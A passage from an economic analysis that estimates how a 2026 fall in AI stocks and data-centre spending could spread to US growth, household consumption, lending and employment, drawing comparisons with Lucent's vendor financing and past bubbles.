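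In credit markets, companies with weaker finances were under the most strain. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose by about half between early October and 4 December, while the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt fell in the week Huang resigned. Some private-credit funds were already restricting withdrawals, which can amplify a fall in markets, but this doesn't show that AI shares caused the restrictions.

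Investors were still willing to fund the best-known AI companies. Anthropic completed its record share offering in November while the Nasdaq was in a correction. Its shares fell about 9% on their second day of trading but stayed above the offering price. OpenAI, which may sell shares to the public in 2027, would be a harder test of investors' confidence because it is burning cash.

Investors were also much less fearful than in past crises. The VIX, a measure of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, reached 27 on 5 November. It had passed 50 during the tariff scare of April 2025 and 80 in both 2008 and 2020. Chris Larkin, a managing director at the broker E*Trade, said that only five of the last 15 corrections from record highs had become bear markets.

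Share prices can recover before the effect of a fall on orders becomes visible, because hyperscalers commit to chips and buildings many months ahead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta usually give detailed spending plans with their results in late January and early February. Cuts to their 2027 plans would be the clearest sign that the autumn fall in share prices had begun to reduce investment.

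## How a market fall would reduce investment, spending and jobs

If hyperscalers cut their planned investment for 2027, builders and equipment makers would lose work at once. A market fall would also affect people with no connection to AI, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less and lenders with losses lend less. The drop in household spending would probably be the largest of the three effects, because Americans own a lot of shares and much of the lost AI investment would have gone to imported equipment.

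### Lost investment

The direct effect of lower AI investment on GDP is

direct loss = AI investment as a share of GDP × fall in that investment × share made at home

Suppose AI investment is 2% of GDP, half of what it buys is American-made, and it falls by 40%. That would reduce GDP by 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.4%. US GDP is about $33.6 trillion, so the loss would be roughly $135 billion a year.

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because it measures only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports. If the company cancels the order, American GDP barely changes.

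An American share of one half is probably too high. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) assumes that companies import 75% of what they buy for data centres, including close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and only about 10% of the construction. Applying his shares for computers and construction to Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus gives an American share of about 35%. If the share is a quarter, the loss in the example drops from 0.4% of GDP to 0.2%.

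The loss also depends on what companies cancel. Stopping work on a half-built data centre reduces American income more than cancelling the chips for a finished one.

Growth could slow even if AI investment didn't fall. If the hyperscalers spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, GDP would hold up, but AI investment would no longer add to its growth.

### How much recent growth came from AI

Economists disagree widely about how much AI investment has added to American growth. In the best-known calculation, Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Excluding this investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Furman added that growth would probably have been higher than that if the boom had not happened.

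A small part of the economy can account for nearly all GDP growth when imports are rising too. Suppose GDP is $1,000 and grows by $10. AI investment rises by $9, imports of AI equipment, which are subtracted from GDP, rise by $7, and everything else rises by $8. AI investment equals 90% of growth, but without the AI boom those imports wouldn't have risen either, and GDP would still have grown by $8.

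The table shows how much the estimates depend on the treatment of imports. Fortune (2025) reports the estimate by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, Tom's Hardware reports the one by the analyst Joseph Politano, and Gizmodo reports the one by Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist. The two most recent estimates are from the bank ING and the economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

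| Estimate by | Period | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, ignoring imports | First half of 2025 | 92% |
| Pantheon | First half of 2025 | 0.5 of 1.1 percentage points |
| Politano, after imports | 2025 | 0.2 of 2.2 percentage points |
| Hatzius, after imports | 2025 | "basically zero" |
| ING, ignoring imports | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% |
| ING, after imports | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 36% |
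| Chinn, after imports | Third quarter of 2026 | about zero |

ING's figure stays high even after subtracting imports, partly because it includes all computers and software, not just those used for AI. Nobody can measure AI's exact contribution because official statistics have no separate category for it. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) suggests that the headline numbers may understate AI's role.

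These calculations all add up what happened. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. In the model, the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the rise in share prices doubled the effect on GDP to 0.6% and increased the reduction in unemployment to 0.3 points.

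Furman attributes the small effect on GDP almost entirely to imports. Investment outside AI has also weakened during the boom. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that high mortgage rates have hurt housing investment, which has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that builders outside AI also struggle to find workers. An AI bust would release some workers and probably lower interest rates, so other construction could replace part of the lost investment. This would take time because developers need land, permits and a buyer before they can hire those workers.

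### How share prices affect spending

Households spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect:

lost spending = fall in share wealth × spending cut per dollar lost

If households cut yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose in the market, a $15 trillion loss would reduce spending by $450 billion a year, or about 1.3% of GDP. Households held roughly $51 trillion of shares and funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*, and probably hold about $60 trillion now, so they would lose about a quarter of the value of their holdings.

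The 3-cent effect is hard to measure because share prices also reflect what investors expect of the economy. If investors foresee a recession, prices fall first and spending falls later, even if no shareholder spends less because of the loss. Poterba and Samwick concluded in 1995 that these expectations explained most of the link between share prices and consumption, and they found little evidence of an important wealth effect.

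Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing American counties. National economic news affects every county, but a rise in share prices adds much more wealth in counties where residents own many shares. They estimated each county's share wealth from the dividends on residents' tax returns, then adjusted for retirement accounts, which those returns don't cover. They then checked whether pay and employment grew faster in counties with more share wealth when the market rose.

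Nearly two years after the market rose, yearly local pay was about $2 higher for each extra $100 of share wealth. Jobs grew in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, and in home building, but not in industries that sell mostly to other places. This suggests that shareholders' spending was the cause. If wealthy counties had simply been better placed to benefit from a growing economy, industries that sell elsewhere should have added jobs too.

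To work out household spending from local pay, the economists allowed for workers spending their extra wages and for the part of each sale that doesn't become wages. They estimated that spending changes by 3.2 cents a year for each dollar change in share wealth. This modest response is about what one would expect from people who treat their shares as a fund to live on for decades.

Other estimates range from 1 cent to 5. In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), Chinn cites Federal Reserve staff research that estimates the response at 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. Ma (2025) reports an estimate of 5 cents from the consultancy Oxford Economics, and Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, reports one of 1 cent from Furman.

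| Estimate by | Spending cut per dollar lost | Effect of a $15 trillion fall | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman (since the pandemic) | 1 cent | $150 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal Reserve staff (2019) | 2.6 cents | $390 billion | 1.2% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 cents | $480 billion | 1.4% |
| Oxford Economics | 5 cents | $750 billion | 2.2% |

Furman favors the low figure because consumption isn't especially high as a share of GDP, although stock wealth has grown enormously. If households had been spending 3 cents of every dollar gained, consumption should be higher. Baker, who has long warned of an AI bubble, suspects that some of the spending is hidden, because people may think of a house purchase as spending while the GDP accounts record it as investment. On his view, the gains have been supporting the economy all along, partly through housing. This disagreement is unresolved,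 and it matters more to the forecast than any dispute about imports.

Spending now responds less to each dollar of share wealth, but households own more shares, so a given percentage fall in the market could reduce spending as much as before. Pringle (2025) quotes Oxford Economics' estimate that households' holdings have grown from 180% of disposable income in 2000 to about 250%. Combined with the Federal Reserve staff's figures for the response per dollar, this implies that a 10% market fall would have cut spending by 0.61% of disposable income in 2000 and would cut it by 0.65% now. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, also find that total consumption responds more strongly to share wealth than it used to.

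### Who owns the shares

Around 60% of American families own some shares, including through funds and pensions, but most own few. Wealthy households hold about 87% of the total, according to RBC Economics figures quoted by Briefs. They also do a large part of the country's spending. Economists at Oxford Economics have estimated that the top 20% of households by income account for 40% of spending (Fortune, 2025), and that higher-income households account for 45–50%.

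Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, thinks the richest 20% are now the only group driving the economy and that their spending depends on high share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). A market fall could reduce that spending, but rich households can also keep it up by saving less. If a family with $5 million of shares lost $1.25 million and cut its spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, it would spend about $37,500 less a year. It might cancel a kitchen renovation and a holiday but still pay its mortgage, whereas a family that loses its only wage can't limit its cuts to luxuries like these.

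An older study by Visa supports this, finding that changes in wealth affected spending on travel and home improvement most and groceries little. The effects peaked about a year after wealth changed and were stronger when asset prices fell than when they rose.

### What a crash would cost households

Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made the most widely quoted estimate in *The Economist* in October 2025. She calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com one could cost American households more than $20 trillion (quoted in *anais do capitalismo mais que tardio 31*, 2025). That loss would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two points, not counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply that households would cut spending by roughly 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, near the middle of the range above.

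*The Economist*'s own estimate was smaller. According to The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, it estimated that a comparable crash would reduce households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP, which it thought would be enough to cause a recession. The two estimates differ partly because they define a dot-com-sized crash differently. The S&P 500 halved between 2000 and 2002, but Chinn's version of the comparison uses a 26% fall in market value, which would have cost households about $13 trillion in mid-2025.

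Baker's estimate is larger still. He calculates that a 30% fall would erase $24 trillion of wealth and reduce spending by $720 billion, or 3 cents per dollar lost. But a $24 trillion loss implies that the shares were worth $80 trillion, which is probably the value of the whole American market, including shares that foreigners own. American households probably hold $60 trillion of shares, so they would lose $18 trillion and, at the same rate, cut spending by $540 billion.

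This autumn's losses were much smaller. Chinn estimated in early November that about a week's fall had cost $3 trillion, enough to reduce consumption by $80 billion, or less than 0.4%. The end of the gains may matter more than the losses. Economists at the Banque de France attribute about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share wealth. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stayed flat in 2026. Consumption rose 2.5% over the year to September, so this slowdown alone would not turn growth negative.

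### Lenders and unrelated borrowers

A dental chain in Ohio may borrow from the same private-credit fund as a data-centre developer in Texas. If the developer defaults, the fund has less to lend to the dental chain, even though the chain's business is as sound as before.

The size of the effect depends on how much capital lenders keep for each dollar of loans. A lender that wants $10 of capital for every $100 of loans has to shrink its loan book by $10 for each dollar of capital it loses and can't replace. So

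lost spending = (capital lost ÷ capital ratio − loans written off) × share that no other lender replaces × share that borrowers would have spent on American output

Suppose lenders write off $60 billion of AI loans and cover half of the loss from profits, so their capital falls by $30 billion. To keep a capital ratio of 10%, they have to shrink their loans by $300 billion. The write-offs account for $60 billion of that, so the lenders cut lending to other borrowers by $240 billion. If rival lenders replace half of that lending, and borrowers would have spent half of the remainder on American goods and services within the year, spending falls by $60 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP.

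These inputs are guesses. The result could easily be close to zero, because large banks hold more capital than the rules require and could absorb such a loss without refusing anyone a loan. The result could also be several times larger if frightened lenders stopped lending to sound borrowers too. Chinn adds in *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) that disorderly markets raise uncertainty, which makes people and companies put off spending.

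Economists have argued since the crash of 1929 about how much a market fall can damage the economy. *The Economic Impact*, a Boston Fed paper, recounts Milton Friedman's view that a market fall can't cause a great depression "unless it produces or is accompanied by a monetary collapse". John Kenneth Galbraith replied that the 1929 crash had deeply depressed consumer spending, business investment and overseas lending. Friedman's claim was about a great depression, though, and a market fall could cause an ordinary recession through lower household spending alone, even if no banks failed.

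### How the loss spreads to jobs

When a data-centre electrician loses $100 of income, she may spend $33 less at American businesses. The rest of the loss shows up as lower savings, lower taxes and fewer imports. Those businesses and their staff then have $33 less income and cut their own spending by $11, and so on. If each round is a third of the previous one, the total is

$100 + $33 + $11 + $4 + … = $100 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = $150

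The multiplier is the ratio of the total loss to the first loss, here 1.5. It is smaller when workers find new jobs quickly or receive generous unemployment benefits.

An investment slump would affect construction workers first. A large data centre can employ more than a thousand people during construction and perhaps one or two hundred once it is running, so most of the jobs disappear when building stops, even if the finished data centres stay busy. Some of these workers would find other building work because the industry is short of labour, but not necessarily in the same town.

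American makers of transformers, cooling systems and cables would lose orders next. The chip factories that would lose most are in Asia. The most exposed technology workers are at AI cloud companies and start-ups that rely on investors' money. Profitable companies would probably start by freezing hiring. Adrien Matray of the Atlanta Fed studied an earlier boom in *What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?* (2026) and found that workers' outcomes varied widely.

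Most of the jobs at risk are probably in consumer services, because household spending is the largest channel. In their county study, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20% rise in share prices increases total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years if the central bank doesn't respond. If a fall of the same size has the opposite effect, the lost hours equal the work of about 1.1 million people. Few of the workers affected would own many shares, but a hotel cleaner, for example, can lose her job when guests spend less because their portfolios have shrunk.

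These job losses differ from those caused by AI replacing workers. An insurer might need fewer staff because AI helps it handle more claims, but in a slump it would dismiss staff because it had fewer customers. If AI were replacing workers, national statistics would show employment falling in particular occupations while output kept growing. In a slump, sales would fall too, and builders and waiters would lose work along with programmers. Jobs lost to a slump also tend to come back when spending recovers.

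Job losses from a slump and from AI can overlap. A company with falling sales has a stronger reason to try AI instead of filling a vacancy, and it may never rehire after the slump. An AI bust could therefore speed up the replacement of workers by AI, even as some of the companies selling AI fail.

### Losses abroad

In an AI bust, American companies would import less, so foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss and American GDP would fall by less. In the example of a 40% fall in AI investment, American companies would spend about $270 billion less. Foreign suppliers would lose about $135 billion of that if half the spending goes on imports, or about $200 billion if 75% does, as Furman assumes.

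Taiwan is the most exposed because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips there and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers. If a third of the lost imports would have come from Taiwan, its companies would lose $45–67 billion of sales, equal to 5–7% of Taiwan's roughly $900 billion GDP. Taiwan's output would fall by less, since some of that money pays for imported parts and machines, but the loss relative to GDP would still be many times larger than the American one.

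South Korea's economy is about twice as large, and it also exports cars and ships. But it is vulnerable to a fall in demand for memory chips, because their price drops sharply when demand weakens, so exporters sell fewer chips and earn less on each. South Korea's semiconductor exports fell by almost a quarter in 2023, when demand for phones and computers was poor. The Kospi's steep drop in July 2026 suggests investors are well aware of the danger.

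Foreign shareholders would lose money as well. Gopinath estimated that a dot-com-sized crash would cost them more than $15 trillion, or about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP. According to Finviz, that is twice their loss in the original crash, relative to GDP. The estimate looks high, because *The Economist* counted $18 trillion of American shares in foreign hands, and even a 50% fall would erase only $9 trillion. Gopinath's figure presumably includes other assets too, such as foreign companies' American subsidiaries.

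Exchange rates could increase or reduce foreign investors' losses. If American shares fell by 30% and the dollar lost 10% against the euro, a European holder would be down 37%. In many past crises the dollar rose instead, which limited foreign investors' losses. *The Economist* expected weaker American demand to spread to Europe, where growth is already low, and to China, where prices are falling. Weaker demand abroad would in turn reduce American exports.

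### Adding the channels together

It is easy to count the same loss twice here. Lower profits at Nvidia are one reason its shares fall, so the wealth effect already includes them. If an AI cloud company can't borrow and buys fewer chips, the lost purchases are part of the fall in AI investment. The credit channel includes only loans to unrelated borrowers. Lower spending by people who lose their jobs belongs in the multiplier.

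The table adds up the effects, through each channel, of a 40% fall in AI investment and a $15 trillion fall in household share wealth. It assumes that 85% of lost household spending would have gone on American output, close to the ratio in Gopinath's figures, and that the multiplier is 1.5. The low case uses Furman's figure of a 1 cent cut in spending for each dollar of lost wealth, takes the American share of AI investment as a quarter, and includes no credit losses. The middle case uses 3 cents, a share of a half, and the credit losses from the example above. The high case uses 5 cents, a share of a half, and double those credit losses. These cases are illustrations and leave out any response by the Federal Reserve or Congress.

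| Percent of GDP | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Household spending | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Credit to other borrowers | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Later rounds of lost spending | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Total loss | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| First-year growth, if normally 2% | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| First-year growth, if normally 1% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The last two rows assume that 60% of the loss arrives in the first year, because households and companies adjust gradually. The high case is probably too high, since the 5-cent estimate may already include some later rounds of spending. In Furman's simulations, unemployment changes by about half a percentage point for each 1% of GDP. At that ratio, the middle case would eventually raise the unemployment rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 2.2 million more unemployed people.

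The same crash can therefore cause a recession in a slow-growing economy but only weaker growth in a faster-growing one. With the middle assumptions for everything else, an economy growing by 2% a year would stop growing if households lost about $22 trillion, more than a third of their share wealth. At 1% growth, a loss of $7 trillion, or about 12%, would be enough. The American economy grew much faster than either rate in the third quarter, but real consumer spending stalled in September, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

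## Which past bubbles ended in recession

No recession followed the US stock market crash of October 1987. A mild recession followed the internet bust of 2000, and a severe one came with the housing bust of 2007. The internet bust is the closest precedent for AI, because companies had spent heavily on physical networks and suppliers had lent their customers the money to buy equipment.

### How Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers

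After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, start-up carriers raised money to lay fibre-optic cable and install switches. Established carriers spent more to keep up, and both relied on forecasts of internet traffic that proved far too high. American telecoms investment reached $120 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of GDP, according to work by the economist Mark Doms that Asia Times (2025) cites.

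Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment arm, was the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. According to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, it made a profit of $4.8 billion on revenue of $38.3 billion in its 1999 financial year. Its main North American rival was Nortel, a Canadian company.

A carrier with few customers couldn't easily get a bank loan for, say, $100 million of switches. Lucent would deliver the switches and lend the carrier the money to buy them, sometimes with extra for installation. It then recorded $100 million of revenue and listed the loan among its assets. The carrier planned to repay the loan by selling bonds or shares, so the arrangement depended on investors continuing to buy them.

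By September 2000 Lucent had promised to lend its customers up to $6.7 billion, about a fifth of a year's revenue, according to an extract from its accounts in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion. Tech Monitor describes Lucent as the most aggressive of the suppliers that offered such loans to attract start-ups.

One of those start-ups was Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. In April 2001 it missed a payment to Lucent, despite several extensions, and filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, which raised Lucent's reported revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed. Separately, the SEC (2004), which regulates American financial markets, charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting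 fraud. Lucent settled and paid a $25 million penalty.

The figures for Lucent Technologies' losses in the table come from the company's *Annual Report 2002*. A provision is money that a company deducts from profit and sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover.

| Financial year to September | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions for bad debts and customer loans | $0.5bn | $2.2bn | $1.3bn |
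| Customer loans outstanding at year-end | | $3.0bn | $1.1bn |
| Reserves against those loans | | $2.1bn | $0.95bn |
| Write-downs of unsold stock | $0.4bn | $2.4bn | $0.6bn |
| Change in revenue | | −26% | −42% |
| Gross margin | | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Loss from continuing operations | | $14.2bn | $11.8bn |

By September 2001 Lucent expected to lose about 70% of what its customers owed on these loans. Provisions for bad debts made up only $3.5 billion of its $26 billion of losses over the two years. Much more of the damage came from lost orders. Revenue fell by 57% in two years, and factories built for a boom were underused, so the gross margin dropped from its usual 40% or more to around 10%. Some of the lost orders had depended on Lucent's loans, but established carriers that paid with their own money cut back too.

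Lucent's shares lost about 77% of their value in 2000, and in February 2001 the company needed $6.5 billion of emergency financing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. Its restructuring charges for the 2001 financial year covered about 39,000 departing employees, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001). Its workforce fell from 153,000 in 1999 to 29,800 in 2006, partly because it sold or spun off several businesses. Nortel lost $27 billion in 2001 and went bankrupt in 2009.

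Nvidia's guarantees are similar in size to Lucent's promised loans, relative to each company's business. They are worth at most $118 billion, about a quarter of Nvidia's annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. But Nvidia earns that much profit in less than six months, while Lucent's promised loans equalled about 17 months of its profit in 1999, a very good year. Nvidia is much better able to honour its promises than Lucent was. It would be less well protected against a loss of orders, which did Lucent more harm than the loans did.

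### The recession of 2001

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The recession began in March 2001, a year after the index peaked. Because a recession can start that long after share prices begin to fall, strong American growth in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence about how the autumn's fall in AI shares will affect the economy.

Companies cut investment first, and inflation-adjusted business investment was about 9% lower in 2002 than in 2000. Lucent said in its 2002 report that American fixed-line carriers had cut capital spending by about 40%, and blamed overcapacity, bankrupt customers and scarce funding as well as the weak economy.

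The 2001 recession was mild by the usual measures. GDP shrank in the first and third quarters of 2001 but still grew by about 1% over the year. The job market took much longer to recover. Unemployment rose from 4.3% in March 2001 to 5.5% in November, when the recession officially ended, and kept rising to 6.3% in June 2003. Employers had cut 2.7 million jobs by August 2003, and total employment didn't regain its previous peak until early 2005. Krugman expects a similarly slow recovery from an AI bust.

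Household spending kept growing throughout, despite the large loss of share wealth. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, Congress cut taxes, and rising house prices let many owners borrow more. The loss of wealth probably still held back spending, but these more than offset it. An AI bust could well follow a different pattern. Less of the damage would come from investment, because most AI equipment is imported, and more from spending, because households now own more shares relative to their income.

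The internet bust was not the only contributor to the 2001 recession. The Fed had been raising interest rates until May 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 hit an economy that was already shrinking. Nobody can say exactly how much of the recession would have happened without the rate increases and the attacks.

### Investment booms compared

In its November 2026 financial stability report, the Fed found that data-centre investment may soon be growing faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s, according to 樊. The Fed compared companies' cash spending on capital projects, according to 财联社's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). It added that the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow for a boom of this size, at least until this year.

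Van Nieuwerburgh looks further back. The table takes its historical averages from his March 2026 draft and its AI projection from his September version.

| Investment boom | Average yearly investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |

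The AI figure is the only forecast in the table, and it changes a lot. Van Nieuwerburgh's March estimate was 2.8%, and in a bust companies would not finish all the projects counted in either estimate. The telecoms average includes the years of low investment after 2000, so the peak-year figure of 1.2% of GDP that Doms found is a better comparison for AI investment, which is now 1% to 2% of GDP.

An investment boom can be large without being dangerous. The interstate highways took up twice as large a share of GDP as telecoms did, but no crash followed. The government paid for the highways, mostly out of fuel taxes, so no lender depended on them turning a profit.

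More of the equipment used in the telecoms boom was also made in North America, so each dollar of cancelled investment reduced American output by more than it would today. A fall in AI investment would have to be considerably larger than the telecoms one to do the same direct damage.

### Five other episodes

The BIS sees a common pattern in canals, railways, electrification and the early internet. According to Statement's *Is the AI Boom Heading for a Dotcom-Style Bust?*, each was a real advance that set off a boom and pushed share prices to unsustainable levels. Outcomes for the wider economy varied much more.

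| Episode | What was overpriced | Who had borrowed | Fall in prices | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845–50 | Railway shares | Shareholders, who still owed most of the price of new shares | About two-thirds | A downturn in 1847–48 |
| United States, 1929–32 | Shares of most kinds | Investors who bought shares on credit | 89% (Dow Jones) | GDP fell by about a quarter by 1933 |
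| United States, October 1987 | Shares of most kinds | Relatively few investors | About a third (S&P 500, August to December) | GDP grew by about 4% in 1988 |
| Japan after 1989 | Shares and land | Companies and property developers | About 60% by 1992 (Nikkei) | Growth fell from about 5% a year to about 1% for a decade |
| US housing, 2007–09 | Houses and mortgage securities | Households, banks and investment firms | About 27% (house prices, 2006–12) | GDP fell by 4% and unemployment reached 10% |

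Buyers of new British railway shares usually paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments as construction advanced. Share prices peaked in 1845, but the companies kept calling in the money and building, so railway investment didn't peak until 1847, when it reached around 7% of British GDP. Investors had to sell other assets and cut their spending to pay the instalments. A bad harvest and a banking panic also hit Britain in 1847, so historians disagree about how much of the downturn to blame on the railways. AI investment could likewise stay high for some time after share prices fall, because hyperscalers have signed leases and purchase contracts for years ahead.

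The American recession that became the Great Depression began in August 1929, two months before the stock market crash. Stockbrokers had lent investors about $8.5 billion to buy shares, roughly 8% of GDP, and the crash forced many of them to sell. But output fell furthest after thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s and depositors lost their savings. It is therefore hard to tell from the 1929 crash what a fall in share prices does on its own.

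Japanese companies had borrowed from banks against land, and both assumed that land prices would keep rising. When prices fell, the banks kept many insolvent borrowers going to avoid admitting the losses. The economy stagnated more than it collapsed in the early 1990s, and the worst of the banking crisis came in 1997–98, eight years after shares peaked. A slow bust like this can do great damage without causing one dramatic recession.

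Shares had risen so fast earlier in 1987 that the S&P 500 ended the year slightly higher than it began, despite the October crash. Households lost gains that most had held for only a few months and had hardly begun to spend. The Fed also promised to lend banks whatever they needed, and few companies had planned investments that depended on high share prices.

In the American housing bust, house prices fell by much less than share prices did in 1987 or 2000, but homebuilding dropped from more than 6% of GDP to about 2.5%, and millions of households owed more than their homes were worth.

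### What larger samples show

Famous bubbles are a biased sample because people remember the ones that ended badly. A fairer test is to take every sharp rise in prices and count how many ended in a crash.

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied American industries from 1926 to 2014 in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed, falling by at least 40% within the next two years. Crashes were much more common after steeper rises. About 20% of industries crashed after beating the market by 50 points, and about 80% did after beating it by 150.

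Selling at the first sign of a bubble wasn't an easy way to make money, though. Industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they did, and returns across all 40 cases were not unusually poor. Crashes were more likely when prices had accelerated, shares were volatile and companies were issuing many new shares.

By this measure, chip shares in 2026 look risky. In the two years to June, the main index of American-listed chip companies beat the S&P 500 by 125 to 150 percentage points, according to figures from the research firm NDR in *重估算力大基建繁荣* (高, 2026). If the historical record still holds, the chance of a crash within two years is between a half and four-fifths. This is only a rough indication, because the chip index isn't one of the industries in the study and 40 cases are too few for precise odds.

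A crash in one industry can also happen without a recession. The chip index last reached this range in February 2021. Its lead over the market peaked that December, and the index fell by more than 40% in 2022. Amazon and Nvidia each lost more than half their value that year, as growth in cloud sales slowed while capital expenditure was still accelerating, but the American economy kept adding jobs throughout.

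Falls in the whole market are more closely linked with recessions, but the link is not consistent. Since 1950, the S&P 500 has fallen by at least 20% from a peak 11 times. Seven of those falls came with recessions, but the other four, in 1962, 1966, 1987 and 2022, did not. The seven don't all show that falling shares cause recessions, since the pandemic caused both in 2020. With only 11 cases, the record is also consistent with a true chance of recession anywhere between about 30% and 90%.

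In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor asked which bubbles do the most harm, using share and house prices in 17 countries since 1870. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They sorted recessions by whether a bubble had come before them and whether bank lending had grown unusually fast.

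Recessions that followed a share bubble without a lending boom were little worse than ordinary ones. When banks had lent heavily during the bubble, the recession was deeper, the recovery slower and a financial crisis more likely. Housing bubbles with a lending boom had the worst results.

The study measures depth by comparing recessions with other recessions, so it leaves out cases like 1987, when no recession followed the crash. The comparison can show how bad a recession is likely to be if one comes, but not how often bubbles lead to recessions.

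The United States in 2026 doesn't have an obvious lending boom of the dangerous kind. According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, household debt is below its historical median relative to GDP. Business debt is high by historical standards but has been shrinking relative to GDP, despite the borrowing for data centres. However, the study counted bank loans, and much of the money for AI comes from bonds and private credit. Those markets were small or non-existent for most of the period since 1870, so there is little historical evidence about busts they financed.

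### Why debt matters more than the size of the fall

American shares lost around $7 trillion in value between 2000 and 2002, and American homes lost a similar amount between 2006 and 2012, when the economy was larger. Yet the recession that came with the housing bust was about ten times as deep as the one that came with the earlier fall in shares, measured by the drop in GDP. Shares also collapsed in 2008, which made the recession worse, but they fell largely because the housing losses had reached the banks.

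Suppose two families each own $200,000 of assets. One has shares and no debt, and the other has a house with a $180,000 mortgage. If both assets lose 20%, each family is $40,000 poorer. The family with shares still has $160,000 and no loan to default on, so it can carry on much as before. The family with the house now owes $20,000 more than the house is worth. It can't repay the loan by selling the house or borrow against it in an emergency. If someone loses a job, the family may default, and the lender then takes a loss.

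Atif Mian, Kamalesh Rao and Amir Sufi found that American households cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for every dollar of housing wealth they lost between 2006 and 2009. That is about twice the usual estimate of 3 cents per dollar of lost share wealth. Households with the most debt cut their spending the most.

Debt also has to be repaid on fixed dates, whatever the borrower's assets are worth by then, while a company that raised money by selling shares can wait years for customers to arrive. Many borrowers missing payments at once leads to the forced selling that Minsky described.

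The internet bust was mild even though telecoms companies had borrowed enormous sums. WorldCom alone had about $41 billion of debt when it failed in 2002. Bondholders, who can't demand early repayment the way depositors can, bore much of the loss. Large American banks came through in good shape and kept lending to households. The damage from a bust therefore depends on who lent the money as well as how much they lent. In this respect, AI borrowing looks more like telecoms than like housing, since bond funds, insurers and private-credit funds hold most of the riskier debt. But private-credit funds borrow from banks, so losses could reach banks by a route that mostly didn't exist in 2002.

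### How well the comparison with AI holds

Philip Jefferson, vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in November 2025 that AI was less of a threat to financial stability than the dot-com boom had been, because activity was more concentrated in established firms with actual earnings (Roland, 2025, *US Fed Gov. Jefferson says AI stock swings pose less threat*). This is a good argument about hyperscalers, since Microsoft or Alphabet could write off a failed data centre and remain very profitable, whereas many of the carriers that Lucent lent to had no other business to pay their debts from.

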